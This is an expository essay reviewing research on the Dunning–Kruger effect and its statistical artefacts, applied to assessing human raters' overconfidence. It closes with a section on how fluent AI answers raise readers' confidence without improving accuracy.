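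After the card puzzles, half the students took a ten-minute lesson in how to solve them, and then all the students reviewed their own answers. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson cut their estimate from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, while those who hadn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Kruger and Dunning assigned the lesson at random, so this is good evidence that learning a method lets people see their earlier mistakes. But the card test was unusual because the top quarter all had perfect scores and the bottom quarter got almost everything wrong. One short lesson could therefore close nearly the whole gap, whereas learning to judge drug doses takes much longer than ten minutes.

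Kruger and Dunning also reported that poor metacognition explained the link between low scores and inflated self-estimates. They measured metacognition by counting how many of their own answers students correctly marked as right or wrong. For the weakest students this comes close to measuring the same thing twice. A student with no right answers who marks seven of them as right gets a metacognition score of three, and will presumably also guess a test score of about seven. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, repeated the research and found no evidence for this kind of link. (Joachim Krueger and Justin Kruger are different people.)

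### What the study did not claim

The top quarter ranked themselves above the bottom quarter on every test in the table, contrary to the popular claim that incompetent people are more confident than experts. The results come closest to that claim in the guesses about the number of logic questions answered correctly, where the bottom quarter guessed 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0. Many websites illustrate the effect with a curve on which confidence rises steeply after a little learning, to a peak labelled "Mt. Stupid", and then collapses. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call this peak an artistic invention, since it doesn't come from real data.

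The theory is about particular skills, not general intelligence. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning said that everyone has pockets of incompetence and regretted that the effect had become an insult.

Kruger and Dunning also expect this effect only where doing a task and judging it take the same knowledge, as in logic but not in golf, where a bad player can see the ball fly into the trees. People also need a "minimal threshold of knowledge, theory, or experience" before they can overrate themselves. For example, hardly anyone who speaks no Slovenian thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs. By this reasoning, a lay rater would realize they can't judge a proof about abelian eightfolds, while a biochemist knows enough to have an opinion about a dose. The threshold may be very low, though, because Fischhoff and Slovic's participants were about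 65% confident on tasks they had not studied at all.

### How loose self-knowledge produces the plot

McIntosh and Della Sala use height and weight as an example. Tall people tend to be heavier, but only loosely, so the shortest 25 people in a group of 100 won't all be among the lightest 25. As a group, they will rank higher for weight than for height, and the tallest 25 will rank lower for weight than for height. Explaining this requires no theory about short people's weight, because the same pattern, called regression to the mean, occurs with any two imperfectly related measures, including test scores and self-estimates.

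Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, and measure everything in standard deviations from the average score. The bottom quarter's scores then average −1.27. Suppose also that self-estimates are as spread out as scores but correlate with them at only 0.3, which is well within the range that Kruger and Dunning found for self-rankings (about 0.05 to 0.40). For any group picked by score:

Average self-estimate = shift + 0.3 × (average score)

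The shift is how much people in general overrate themselves. If it is zero, the bottom quarter's self-estimates average −0.38, which is 0.89 too high, and the top quarter's are 0.89 too low. These gaps appear without anyone having a special blind spot, since everyone's self-estimate follows their score by the same rule and with the same amount of random error.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and agreed that regression made some overestimation among the lowest scorers almost inevitable. But they argued that regression alone should affect both ends equally. In their data, the bottom quarter's estimates of themselves were off by nearly four times as much as the top quarter's.

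Krueger and Mueller answered that a second ingredient, the better-than-average effect, makes the errors lopsided. People in general tend to rate themselves above average. In one survey of college professors, 94% said their work was above average, and in another, 42% of engineers put theirs in the top 5%. In the example, a shift of 0.4 puts the average self-estimate at about the 66th percentile, as in Kruger and Dunning's humour study:

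| Quarter, by score | Average score | Self-estimate, no shift | Self-estimate, shift of 0.4 | Error, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | −0.38 | 0.02 | +1.29 |
| Second | −0.32 | −0.10 | 0.30 | +0.62 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| Top | 1.27 | 0.38 | 0.78 | −0.49 |

In the familiar plot of estimated against actual skill, the bottom quarter think they are average, and the top quarter are only somewhat too modest. When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed either regression to the mean or the better-than-average effect from their own data, the bottom quarter's errors were no longer larger than the top quarter's.

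The humour study's published figures allow a rough check of the regression explanation. Self-rankings averaged the 66th percentile and correlated with scores at 0.39. The reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 18.4 points for self-rankings, compared with about 28.9 for true percentile ranks. Self-rankings should therefore rise by 0.39 × 18.4/28.9, or about 0.25 points, for each point of true rank. That predicts a self-ranking of 57 for the bottom quarter, whose actual average was 58. It also predicts an overestimate of 45 points at the bottom and an underestimate of 12 at the top, a ratio of nearly four to one. Regression and a general upward shift in self-rankings would therefore produce about the same lopsidedness that Kruger and Dunning cited as evidence against regression.

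However, the check assumes the weak correlation without explaining it. Poor insight is an obvious possible explanation for why students' self-rankings followed their scores so loosely. The dual-burden account makes the more specific claim that insight is worse among the least skilled students than among the most skilled. A plot of four averages can't show that difference, because the example produces the same plot with equal insight at every skill level.

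The shift can also go the other way, as it did on the hard quizzes that Moore and Healy gave. McIntosh and Della Sala describe a 2006 experiment in which Burson and colleagues made a quiz harder by demanding very precise answers. People became pessimistic about their rank, so the worst performers were fairly accurate while the best greatly underestimated themselves. A shift of −0.4 produces the same reversal in the example, with errors of +0.49 at the bottom and −1.29 at the top. The dual-burden account does not explain this reversal.

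### One score used twice

Kruger and Dunning used each student's score twice, first to sort students into quarters and then to calculate each student's error (self-estimate minus score). McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping". A low score, whatever its cause, both puts a student in the bottom quarter and makes the student's error larger.

In an extreme case described by Social Science Space, a computer gives everyone a random score and a random self-estimate between 1 and 100. The bottom quarter beat 12.5% of the others on average, but their self-estimates average 50, so they appear to overestimate themselves by 37.5 points. Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016), in *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, used random numbers in this way to model a real dataset, in which 1,154 people had assessed their own science literacy and then taken a test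 of it. They found that several kinds of graph that psychologists commonly use, including lines joining the averages of quarters, introduced misleading patterns. Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, add that such graphs look meaningful even when the dataset is too small to be reliable, and the bottom quarter in the 1999 logic study had 11 people.

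The 2016 paper recommends plotting each person's score against their self-estimate as a single dot, then drawing a best-fit line. Random numbers plotted this way produce a shapeless cloud and a flat line, which nobody would mistake for a finding about people. If the line slopes upwards, people have some idea of how well they did.

Researchers can also group people by their self-estimates instead of their test scores. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends this approach, plotting actual results against predictions, in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021). In the worked example, the quarter with the highest self-estimates would rate themselves 1.67 on average but score only 0.38 on the test, an overestimate of 1.29. The quarter with the lowest self-estimates would underestimate themselves by 0.49. With the same data, the most overconfident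 group is now the one with the highest self-estimates. This grouping is more useful to an overseer, who can ask any rater for a self-estimate but usually doesn't know their true accuracy.

Luck in the test adds to the pattern even when people know their own skill exactly. If a large group of raters each judge 20 answers, and all know they have a 65% chance of being right on each, everyone will predict a score of 13. By chance, the bottom quarter will average a little over 10, so they will seem to have overestimated themselves by nearly three answers. On the next 20 answers, the same raters will average about 13.

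People use "regression to the mean" for both this kind of luck and self-estimates that follow skill only loosely, and according to the blog Replication Index, the label has caused a lot of confusion. Dunning told Nautilus that standard corrections for regression reduce the effect only a little. Such corrections usually account for luck in the test. Krueger and Mueller's argument still holds after them, because even a test with no luck would produce the familiar plot if self-estimates followed scores loosely and ran too high.

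Luck could explain more of the pattern on some of the 1999 tests than on others. On the grammar test, the top quarter scored 7.2 questions higher than the bottom quarter and estimated their scores 4.0 questions higher, so estimates rose by 0.56 for each extra right answer. This would happen if luck caused 44% of the variation in scores, which is plausible with 20 questions, and students judged their underlying skill accurately except that all of them overrated it by about two questions. On the logic test, estimates did not rise with scores, so luck can't be the main explanation there. Luck also can't explain why people who solved an average of 0.3 card puzzles thought they had solved 5.5. Those students were presumably applying a wrong method with some confidence, which largely fits the dual-burden account.

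Careless participants are another source of noise. Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, collected 11,229 science-literacy scores with self-ratings and simulated the same number of participants answering at random. Somebody who clicks through a test without reading it gets a low score and may give any self-rating. In their data, such guessers could account for nearly all the participants who grossly overestimated themselves. This doesn't prove that those participants were guessing, but a company that finds wildly overconfident raters should check whether they read the answers.

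### The ends of the scale

A person at the 12th percentile can underrate themselves by at most 12 points but can overrate themselves by 87. Near the top of the scale, the reverse is true. Random errors will therefore push self-estimates up at the bottom and down at the top.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that these limits are enough to explain the effect. They studied 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their grade out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. On average, the students predicted 38.6 and scored 39.8, so they were not overconfident as a group. Weak students still predicted too high and strong students too low.

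In the simplest version of the model, a prediction is the true grade plus a random error, and any prediction below 0 or above 100 is moved to the limit. Magnus and Peresetsky estimated the standard deviation of the error at 12.5 points. At that value, a student with a grade of 0 would overestimate by 5 points on average, but a student with 25 would overestimate by only a tenth of a point, because their predictions hardly ever reach the limit. A fuller version lets the limits vary, since no student predicts exactly 0 or 100, and it fits the weaker students well. But to fit the strong students closely too, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the standard deviation of the error to 29.6, while the standard deviation of the real gaps between prediction and grade was only 13.0. The limits probably explain part of the pattern, mostly at the extremes, and imprecise self-knowledge can explain the rest.

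### The hard–easy effect

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the paper *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* Kruger and Dunning summarise it as finding that people are worse calibrated on difficult tasks, for which they lack the knowledge, than on easy ones. Later work describes a hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

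Kruger and Dunning saw their result as the hard–easy effect with unskilled people in place of difficult tasks. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) suggests that the Dunning–Kruger effect may simply follow from the hard–easy effect, because a task that is hard for one person can be easy for another. For example, dosing questions are hard for a biochemist but would be easy for a clinical pharmacologist.

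In the Nautilus interview, Dunning explains the hard–easy effect by saying that people always settle on the best answer they can find, so they are always at least moderately confident in it. Suppose everyone's average confidence is 75%, whatever the questions. Someone who gets 55% right is then overconfident by 20 points, someone who gets 75% right has no bias, and someone who gets 95% right is underconfident by 20 points. So up to 75% accuracy, people who know more also seem to be better at judging how much they know. But nobody's confidence in this example contains any information about their accuracy. The person who gets 75% right appears self-aware only because their accuracy happens to match everyone's average confidence.

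Researchers also dispute whether the hard–easy effect is an artefact. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in people's confidence reports can make the same data look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how researchers group them. Suppose half of a rater's items are hard, with a 60% chance of a right verdict, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The rater can tell which are which and reports 60% or 90% confidence accordingly, but one time in five gives the wrong figure by mistake. Average confidence is then 66% on the hard items and 84% on the easy ones. The rater therefore shows the hard–easy effect, appearing overconfident by 6 percentage points on hard items and underconfident by 6 on easy ones.

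If we group the same verdicts by the rater's stated confidence, those given at 90% are right 84% of the time and those given at 60% are right 66% of the time. The rater therefore seems overconfident when sure and underconfident when unsure, even though confidence and accuracy both average 75% over all items.

In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson pointed out that researchers usually define a hard item by low accuracy, then calculate bias by subtracting the same accuracy from confidence. Kruger and Dunning's plot uses one score for both purposes in the same way. Confidence scales also have a minimum and a maximum, so reporting errors can only raise stated confidence when someone is purely guessing, as on Fischhoff and Slovic's impossible tasks, and can only lower it when someone is certain. When Juslin and his colleagues controlled for both problems, the hard–easy effect almost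 disappeared.

The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Juslin argued in 1993 that people are well calibrated when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment. Tests often include questions because they mislead people. "The usual dose of a tablet is once a day or more" is a decent rule for most drugs, and a biochemist who relied on it with 85% confidence might be about right over a random sample of prescriptions but would look badly overconfident on a test full of drugs like methotrexate. This doesn't excuse the verdict on methotrexate, but a company can't learn its raters' usual overconfidence from a set of trick questions.

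### False estimates and false explanations

Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that "there is an effect, but it does not reflect human nature". Gelman points out that even if regression explains the whole pattern, people with low ability still overestimate how well they will do. For oversight, that overestimate matters more than its cause. A rater who is right 55% of the time but says 75%, because nearly everyone says about 75%, will still decide cases that should have gone to a specialist.

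Some raters score badly on a test partly because of bad luck, which makes them look more overconfident than they are. If an overseer gives raters 20 trial items and picks out the lowest scorers, part of their apparent overconfidence will disappear on the next 20 items, even if the overseer does nothing in between. A training course held between the two tests would get credit for that improvement. Only the overconfidence that remains on the new items is a reason to distrust those raters.

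How an overseer can correct for overestimation also depends on which explanation is right. An overseer can subtract a bias that all raters share, but if the weakest raters can't see their own mistakes, subtracting a bias won't help them tell which of their judgments are wrong.

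## Tests that separate poor self-knowledge from statistical artefact

The weakest members of a group can appear to overestimate themselves most for several reasons. Bad luck may have lowered their scores, or everyone's self-estimates may be only loosely related to their skill. Kruger and Dunning's dual-burden theory is that the weakest are also the worst at seeing their own mistakes. A plot of the averages for each quarter of the group looks much the same whichever explanation is true, so researchers have devised other tests.

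People can also overlook mistakes without the weakest being any blinder than the rest. As Replication Index points out, someone who gets every answer right has no mistakes to overlook. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test notices 30% of their own mistakes and never doubts a right answer. Then:

Self-estimate = score + 0.7 × (20 − score) = 14 + 0.3 × score

A person with 8 right answers will guess that they got 16.4, and a person with 18 will guess 19.4. The weaker person's error is six times as large, even though both are equally good at noticing a mistake. To support the dual-burden theory, a test has to show that weak performers are worse than strong ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

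### Sorting people by one test and scoring them on another

The bad luck that lowers someone's exam score also makes their prediction look too high, but it doesn't affect an exam they took a year earlier. To correct for this luck, researchers can therefore group people by their scores on one test and calculate their overestimation from another.

Krueger and Mueller found no evidence in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* that weaker students were more overconfident. In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) suspect that the tests were too unreliable to detect such a pattern. Students' scores on two rounds of the same test correlated at only 0.17 for the hard test and 0.56 for the easy one. If overconfidence really fell by 0.6 points for each extra point of skill, sorting students by their hard-test scores would make it appear to fall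 by only about 0.1 points.

Kruger and Dunning replied in 2002 by reanalysing their original data. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, added studies in more realistic settings. They estimated how much noise the test scores contained and checked whether the effect persisted without it. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, reports that the effect remained quite robust.

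Feld and colleagues object to the adjustment. By their account, Ehrlinger and colleagues measured how overestimation changed with test scores, then divided the slope by the test's reliability (the share of variation in scores that comes from real skill). But they had used the same scores to calculate overestimation, so the slope was already too steep, and the division made it steeper. The table shows what each method would find if luck caused half the variation in scores:

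| Method | Slope if overconfidence is unrelated to skill | Slope if overconfidence falls by 0.6 per point of skill |
|---|---|---|
| One test for sorting and scoring | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| One test, slope divided by reliability | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| A second test for sorting | 0 | −0.3 |
| A second test as an instrument | 0 | −0.6 |

Dividing by reliability would have been correct if the researchers had predicted people's self-estimates instead of their errors, because the score would then have appeared in the calculation only once.

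Feld and colleagues used the method in the last row. Four weeks before an exam, economics students at Maastricht University predicted their grades on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for a €20 voucher. The researchers had complete data for 67 students. They first used each student's average grade from the previous year to predict the exam grade, then measured how overestimation changed with this predicted grade. Luck in the exam could not have influenced grades from at least eight months earlier.

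Without the correction, each extra grade point went with 0.77 points less overestimation. With it, the figure was 0.60, and the equation was:

Overconfidence = 4.5 − 0.60 × skill

A student whose skill corresponds to a grade of 4.5 would overestimate their grade by 1.8 points, while one at 7.8 would underestimate it by 0.2. Luck therefore explained part of the effect in this group, but not most of it. However, the sample was small, and the correction treats being worse at this course than at others as bad luck.

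Dunning cites this result as evidence that the effect is real. It is good evidence that weak students expect too much, but much weaker evidence for the dual burden. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) explains that a second test removes luck in the scores but leaves the noise in people's self-estimates. A slope of −0.60 means that students' estimates of their skill rose by 0.40 points for each point of real skill. Their predictions also varied less than half as much as their grades. Both facts are consistent with a group in which everyone judges their own ability equally imprecisely and most people guess about 7. Because the equation is a straight line, it can't show whether the weaker students judged themselves less precisely.

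### Changing the difficulty

If the least skilled lack insight, they should still misjudge themselves most when a task becomes harder. But when Burson, Larrick and Klayman set a harder quiz in 2006, people in general became pessimistic, so the best performers made the largest errors. They explain both patterns as imprecise self-estimates combined with general optimism or pessimism ("noise plus bias").

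This is strong evidence that the size of people's errors in self-assessment doesn't directly measure their insight. The worst performers on the hard quiz may have had no more insight than before, since a pessimistic guess would have been close to their true rank whether or not they could see their mistakes. But the experiment asked people to rank themselves, which also requires guessing how others did. Kruger and Dunning had already argued that skilled people rank themselves too low because they overrate others. A skilled person could therefore be badly wrong about their rank and still know exactly which of their answers were right.

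Another test adjusts the difficulty for each person. In *Wise Up*, McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) asked people to point at dots that flashed on a touchscreen, or at the place where a dot had been. People rated each attempt and also estimated their overall accuracy. As usual, less accurate people overestimated themselves more, and they also had poorer insight into individual attempts. The researchers then gave less accurate people bigger dots and more accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half the time. According to McIntosh and Della Sala, the less accurate people no longer overestimated their success more than the others, but they still had poorer insight.

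The adjustment separated skill from success rate, which normally go together, and overestimation followed the success rate. Defenders of the dual burden can object that pointing is like golf, where Kruger and Dunning never expected their theory to apply. That limits what we can infer from the experiment about reasoning or medicine. But it is also a problem for the theory, because the familiar plot appeared in a task where the theory doesn't predict it.

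A study could do the same with raters. A biochemist and a clinical pharmacologist could both judge pharmacology answers, with the pharmacologist given much harder ones so that each is right 70% of the time. Any difference in how well their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones could not then come from a difference in accuracy.

### Looking for scatter and curvature

In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed two tests that use every person's result instead of four group averages. Both start by plotting self-estimates against scores and fitting a straight line. Imprecise self-estimates flatten the line and general optimism raises it, but neither makes the relationship curve or scatters the points more widely at one end.

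The Glejser test checks whether self-estimates are more scattered among weak performers, as they should be if weak performers know less about their ability. Researchers measure how far each person's self-estimate lies from the fitted line, in either direction, and see whether that distance shrinks as scores rise. The test for curvature adds a squared term to the equation of the line. If self-estimates follow scores more closely among skilled people, the line should be fairly flat at low scores and become steeper as scores rise.

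Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both tests to people's estimates of their own intelligence and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect was mostly an artefact, because people misjudged their intelligence by about the same amount at every level. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result probably came from a coding decision. Participants had compared their intelligence with other people's, and the researchers converted the answers into IQ points in equal steps, although IQ scores follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds about 16. Equal steps therefore shrink differences at the extremes, where unequal scatter should appear. Hiller's objection makes this finding poor evidence against the effect, but doesn't show that the effect is real.

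The Glejser test also can't distinguish overestimation from underestimation, a weakness Gignac later acknowledged. If weak performers all applied the same wrong rule and rated themselves about 40 points too high, they would show very little scatter despite having no insight.

Experts may still differ from novices in how widely their self-assessment errors vary. In 2017 Nuhfer and colleagues compared detailed self-assessments of scientific skill with test results for more than a thousand people, from new undergraduates to professors. According to McIntosh and Della Sala, the professors' errors fell in a narrower range, while the novices underestimated themselves as often as they overestimated themselves. Dunning replies that the researchers sorted people into crude categories, such as overconfident by more or less than 20 points, which lost much of the detail.

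In the most thorough recent comparison of these tests, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked 425 people, and then another 317, to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick or a car tyre. Five or six judges scored every idea. Participants rated their own creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with others. Comparing quarters produced the Dunning–Kruger pattern under every condition, but the other two tests did not consistently support it. Lebuda and colleagues found a similar split in earlier work on intelligence and financial literacy, where the test for curvature gave only tentative support, and only for verbal intelligence.

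Creativity is a hard case for any of these tests. In the first experiment, the score came from only two objects, and results for the two agreed only modestly (a reliability of 0.53). For the general question, people rated how far they agreed that they could come up with creative ideas, which is not an estimate of a score. Noise of this kind can hide a slight curve, and a few hundred people are quite possibly too few to find one.

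### A model fitted to thousands of people

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, looked for the curve in much larger samples. They gave two of the original tests, grammar and logic, to about 3,500 online participants each. Each test had 20 questions with five options, and participants estimated their score afterwards.

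The researchers compared two versions of a mathematical model. In both, people start with a belief about their own ability. They judge each of their answers right or wrong, sometimes mistakenly, and revise the belief by Bayes' rule, which weighs new evidence against what they believed before. The initial belief pulls everyone's estimate towards the same value. Weak performers will therefore overestimate themselves even if they judge their answers as well as anyone else. In the simpler version, everybody has the same chance of misjudging an answer. In the other, the chance depends on the score:

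Chance of misjudging an answer = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ maximum score)

Here ε₀ is the chance of misjudging for someone who scores zero, and α is how much that chance falls for someone with a perfect score. A higher initial belief raises the line of self-estimates, a higher chance of misjudging flattens it, and a positive α makes it curve.

The version with a positive α fitted both datasets better. In the best fit for the grammar test, people with the lowest possible score misjudged 45% of their answers and people with a perfect score misjudged 35%. For the logic test, the figures were 50%, no better than chance, and 35%. The statistical evidence for the difference was strong, and a simple curve also fitted the data better than a straight line.

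The difference is small. Letting the chance of misjudgement vary reduced the model's total squared error by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. When Jansen and colleagues plotted quartile averages, the two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable. Before the experiments, they had simulated samples of 4,000 people from pilot data, and only 85% of the grammar simulations and 82% of the logic simulations favoured the version with a positive α. A study the size of Lebuda and colleagues' could easily miss a curve this slight, so the negative results from smaller samples are weak evidence against it.

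The main objection is that participants in these experiments didn't judge individual answers. Jansen and colleagues inferred the chance of misjudging an answer from a single estimate of the total at the end, and something other than misjudgement could have flattened the line among low scorers. Careless participants are an obvious possibility, since people who click at random score about 4 out of 20 and may guess any total. Nuhfer and Fleisher's 2026 simulations show how much such people can distort the results. Jansen and colleagues excluded participants who failed questions about the instructions or finished in under five minutes, and they got much the same result when they included everyone. But some careless participants could have passed both checks.

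### Measuring insight answer by answer

In a preregistered 2022 experiment, McIntosh and colleagues measured insight directly in 151 students and graduates. Each puzzle showed a pattern of shapes with one piece missing, and participants chose between two possible pieces. The first 48 puzzles measured their skill. For the next 90, they also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"), then estimated their score and rank. The researchers could therefore sort people by their skill on the first set and measure everything else on the second.

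As usual, less skilled people overestimated themselves more. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Performance (d′) had a correlation of 0.66 with the information in people's confidence (meta-d′), which agrees with Jansen and colleagues' model. But metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) did not increase with performance (correlation −0.13, uncertainty interval −0.29 to 0.05). Weak performers had less information about the puzzles, but they used it about as well as strong performers used theirs.

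The weak performers were also less confident. On puzzles they got wrong, weak and strong performers had about the same average confidence, below 2.5, but strong performers were much surer of their right answers. A supervisor who sent every low-confidence answer to a specialist would therefore catch about the same share of each group's mistakes, but would also send many more right answers from the weak performers.

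People disagree about whether this makes the weak performers well calibrated. The weakest answered barely better than chance but had an average confidence of 2.3, close to the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues consider that level of confidence appropriate, since strong performers gave similar ratings when they were wrong, and people may avoid the lowest rating because it seems to mean that an answer is definitely wrong. Their defence is reasonable, but these ratings can't be used to test it because "2" doesn't correspond to any probability. A scale from 50% to 100% would have shown whether people knew they were guessing.

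McIntosh and colleagues also used path analysis, which divides a correlation among the routes that could produce it, to test whether differences in insight caused the overestimation. For estimates of rank, overestimation had a correlation of −0.54 with skill. The route through performance contributed −0.69, and the routes through metacognition together contributed +0.15, which slightly weakened the correlation. They conclude that their data refute the dual-burden theory.

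That conclusion seems too strong, for two reasons. First, overestimation is the self-estimate minus performance, so performance will dominate any such analysis unless self-estimates follow it closely, and the analysis doesn't explain why they follow it so loosely. Second, the planned analysis was inconclusive for estimates of the score itself. Metacognition contributed −0.12, in the direction the dual-burden theory predicts, but the margin of error ran from −0.32 to 0.08. The contribution changed sign only after the researchers removed some of the routes.

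A later, unplanned comparison that appears to rule out any role for metacognition is probably invalid. It uses a score called AIC, which can only compare models of the same data. The score improved by roughly 1,300 to 1,400 points for each variable the researchers left out, as one would expect if the smaller models had less data to describe.

Puzzles with abstract shapes probably also leave little room for firm but mistaken beliefs. According to Dunning, the effect is strongest when people hold such beliefs about a task. One of his examples is a question about £100 invested for 20 years at 5% compound interest. The right answer is £265, but people who think that money grows by the same amount each year answer £200. When experimenters asked how likely each answer was to be right, these people gave high probabilities, while people without a clear theory were more aware that they didn't know.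 The biochemist who reasons that an enzyme blocker must work best as a daily dose is in the same position as the people who answer £200. If that rule causes most of the biochemist's mistakes, they will be most confident when they are wrong.

Dunning also cites a resuscitation course in which 36 of 95 medical students failed the test. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. This comparison avoids dividing people into quarters, but if nearly all the students expected to pass, those who failed would look unaware however much insight they had. The change after the video is better evidence. Fourteen more students recognised that they had failed, so they knew enough to judge the attempt and had missed the problem while performing it. The other 19 fit the dual-burden theory better.

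### Where the dispute stands

Several findings hold whichever explanation is right. People who do badly at a task usually think they did better than they did, and Feld and colleagues' experiment shows that this remains true after correcting for luck. Using the same scores to sort people into groups and to measure their performance exaggerates the pattern. Weak performers are also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. McIntosh and colleagues regard this last finding as rather uninteresting, because people who lack the information to answer a question also lack the information to check their answer. It still matters for oversight, because a rater from a neighbouring field has incomplete information.

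Researchers still disagree about whether this poorer discrimination causes weak performers to overestimate themselves. The large grammar and logic experiments suggest that it contributes a little, while the puzzle experiment suggests that it has no effect or slightly reduces overestimation. These experiments used different tasks and measures, and only the puzzle experiment recorded confidence in each answer. An experiment with several thousand people could settle much of the disagreement if it used a separate test to sort them by skill and recorded how probable they thought it was that each answer was correct. Running the same experiment with questions that invite a particular wrong rule could also settle much of it, because Dunning's account predicts confident mistakes on those questions.

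Newer work has not ended the disagreement. Besides the creativity experiments, a 2024 paper, *Unskilled and unaware*, reports that low performers who misjudged their scores more were also more confident in their estimates (higher "second-order judgements"). This may reflect general confidence rather than a double failure of insight, because the low performers who misjudge their scores most are mainly those who guess high, and a generally confident person may both guess high and feel sure of the guess. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons earlier described people who made overconfident predictions despite knowing fairly accurately how their skill compared with others', so optimism about results doesn't require ignorance of one's rank.

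Incompetent people are not generally surer of themselves than experts, and the puzzle experiment found the reverse. Plotting self-estimates for each quarter of scores does not show that the least skilled have a special blind spot. The effect is still a practical concern, even though regression may explain the pattern. Dunning mentions a group of more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology placement, in which those who got a D+ or lower had expected a B− on average, so they had no obvious reason to ask for help.

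### Analysing raters' self-assessments

To find out whether its weaker raters are overconfident, a company should sort them by one set of items and score them on another. Alternating items between the sets is better than sorting by the first half of the work and scoring on the second, because it spreads practice and fatigue evenly over both sets. In the puzzle experiment, average performance rose from 56 on the first set to 78 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. McIntosh and colleagues think people may have underestimated their scores because they remembered how hard the early puzzles had felt.

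Sorting raters by training prevents bad luck from putting someone in the weaker group. If the company compares biochemists with clinical pharmacologists, it knows who belongs to which group before anyone rates an item. Luck still affects each rater's accuracy, but it should largely average out within a group.

For individual raters, the company also needs to allow for chance. Suppose that raters judge 50 trial items each and get 65% right on average, and that their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 50 items, luck adds variation with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, so real differences cause about 58% of the variance in scores. A rater who gets 55% right has probably been somewhat unlucky:

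Best estimate of true accuracy = 65% + 0.58 × (55% − 65%) = about 59%

If this rater's average confidence is 75%, they appear overconfident by 20 points, but the best estimate of their overconfidence is 16 points. If each rater judged 200 items, luck would affect the scores less, and the best estimate of this rater's accuracy would be about 56.5%.

Self-estimates are noisy too. A rater who says "80%" after one batch might have said "70%" on another day. Asking after several batches lets the company measure this variation and average some of it out. If weak raters' estimates are still far too high after averaging, day-to-day variation is not the reason.

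The company should report resolution as well as bias. Bias largely reflects how often raters are right, so weak raters will nearly always look worse on it, even if their confidence is a good guide to which verdicts need checking. To decide which verdicts to escalate, the company needs the type-2 area rather than meta-d′/d′, because uninformative doubts waste a specialist's time equally whether the rater lacks knowledge or insight.

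Few companies will have the thousands of raters needed to test the dual-burden theory by looking for a curve, and a flat result from 60 people would be very weak evidence. They can learn more by examining confident mistakes. If many of a biochemist's wrong verdicts at 90% confidence involve dosing schedules, the likely cause is a mistaken rule about doses, which the biochemist could not identify from a general warning about overconfidence.

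## What a fluent AI answer does to a reader's confidence

A biochemist who approves a daily dose of methotrexate may be relying on a mistaken rule about enzymes. But the AI answer itself also encourages confidence, regardless of what the biochemist knows. It is grammatical, expresses no doubt, and includes an explanation, and the sentence with the wrong dose is as well written as the three correct ones.

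### Cues that take the place of checking

When people can't check a text's claims, they look for signs that usually go with accuracy. Someone who understands a subject tends to write about it clearly, so readers take clear prose as a good sign. They also tend to trust answers that are long and detailed, give reasons, or use many familiar terms.

These signs are fairly useful with human writers. A pharmacist who had forgotten the methotrexate schedule would probably hesitate, leave out the dose or tell the reader to check it. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy* explains that a model produces text by predicting the next most likely word from patterns in its training data, and that false statements persist even when developers add filters or web search. "Once a day" is a very common phrase after a dose, so a model could easily write it where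 "once a week" belongs.

Rowe (2026), in *Fluency is not evidence of quality*, argues that fluency no longer indicates quality, but readers still trust it out of habits they formed when clear writing was a sign of real thinking. Part of the argument is that a cue can separate right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between them, and nearly all AI answers are fluent. A reader who adds 20 points of confidence for good prose will add them to every answer, which raises average confidence without improving resolution.

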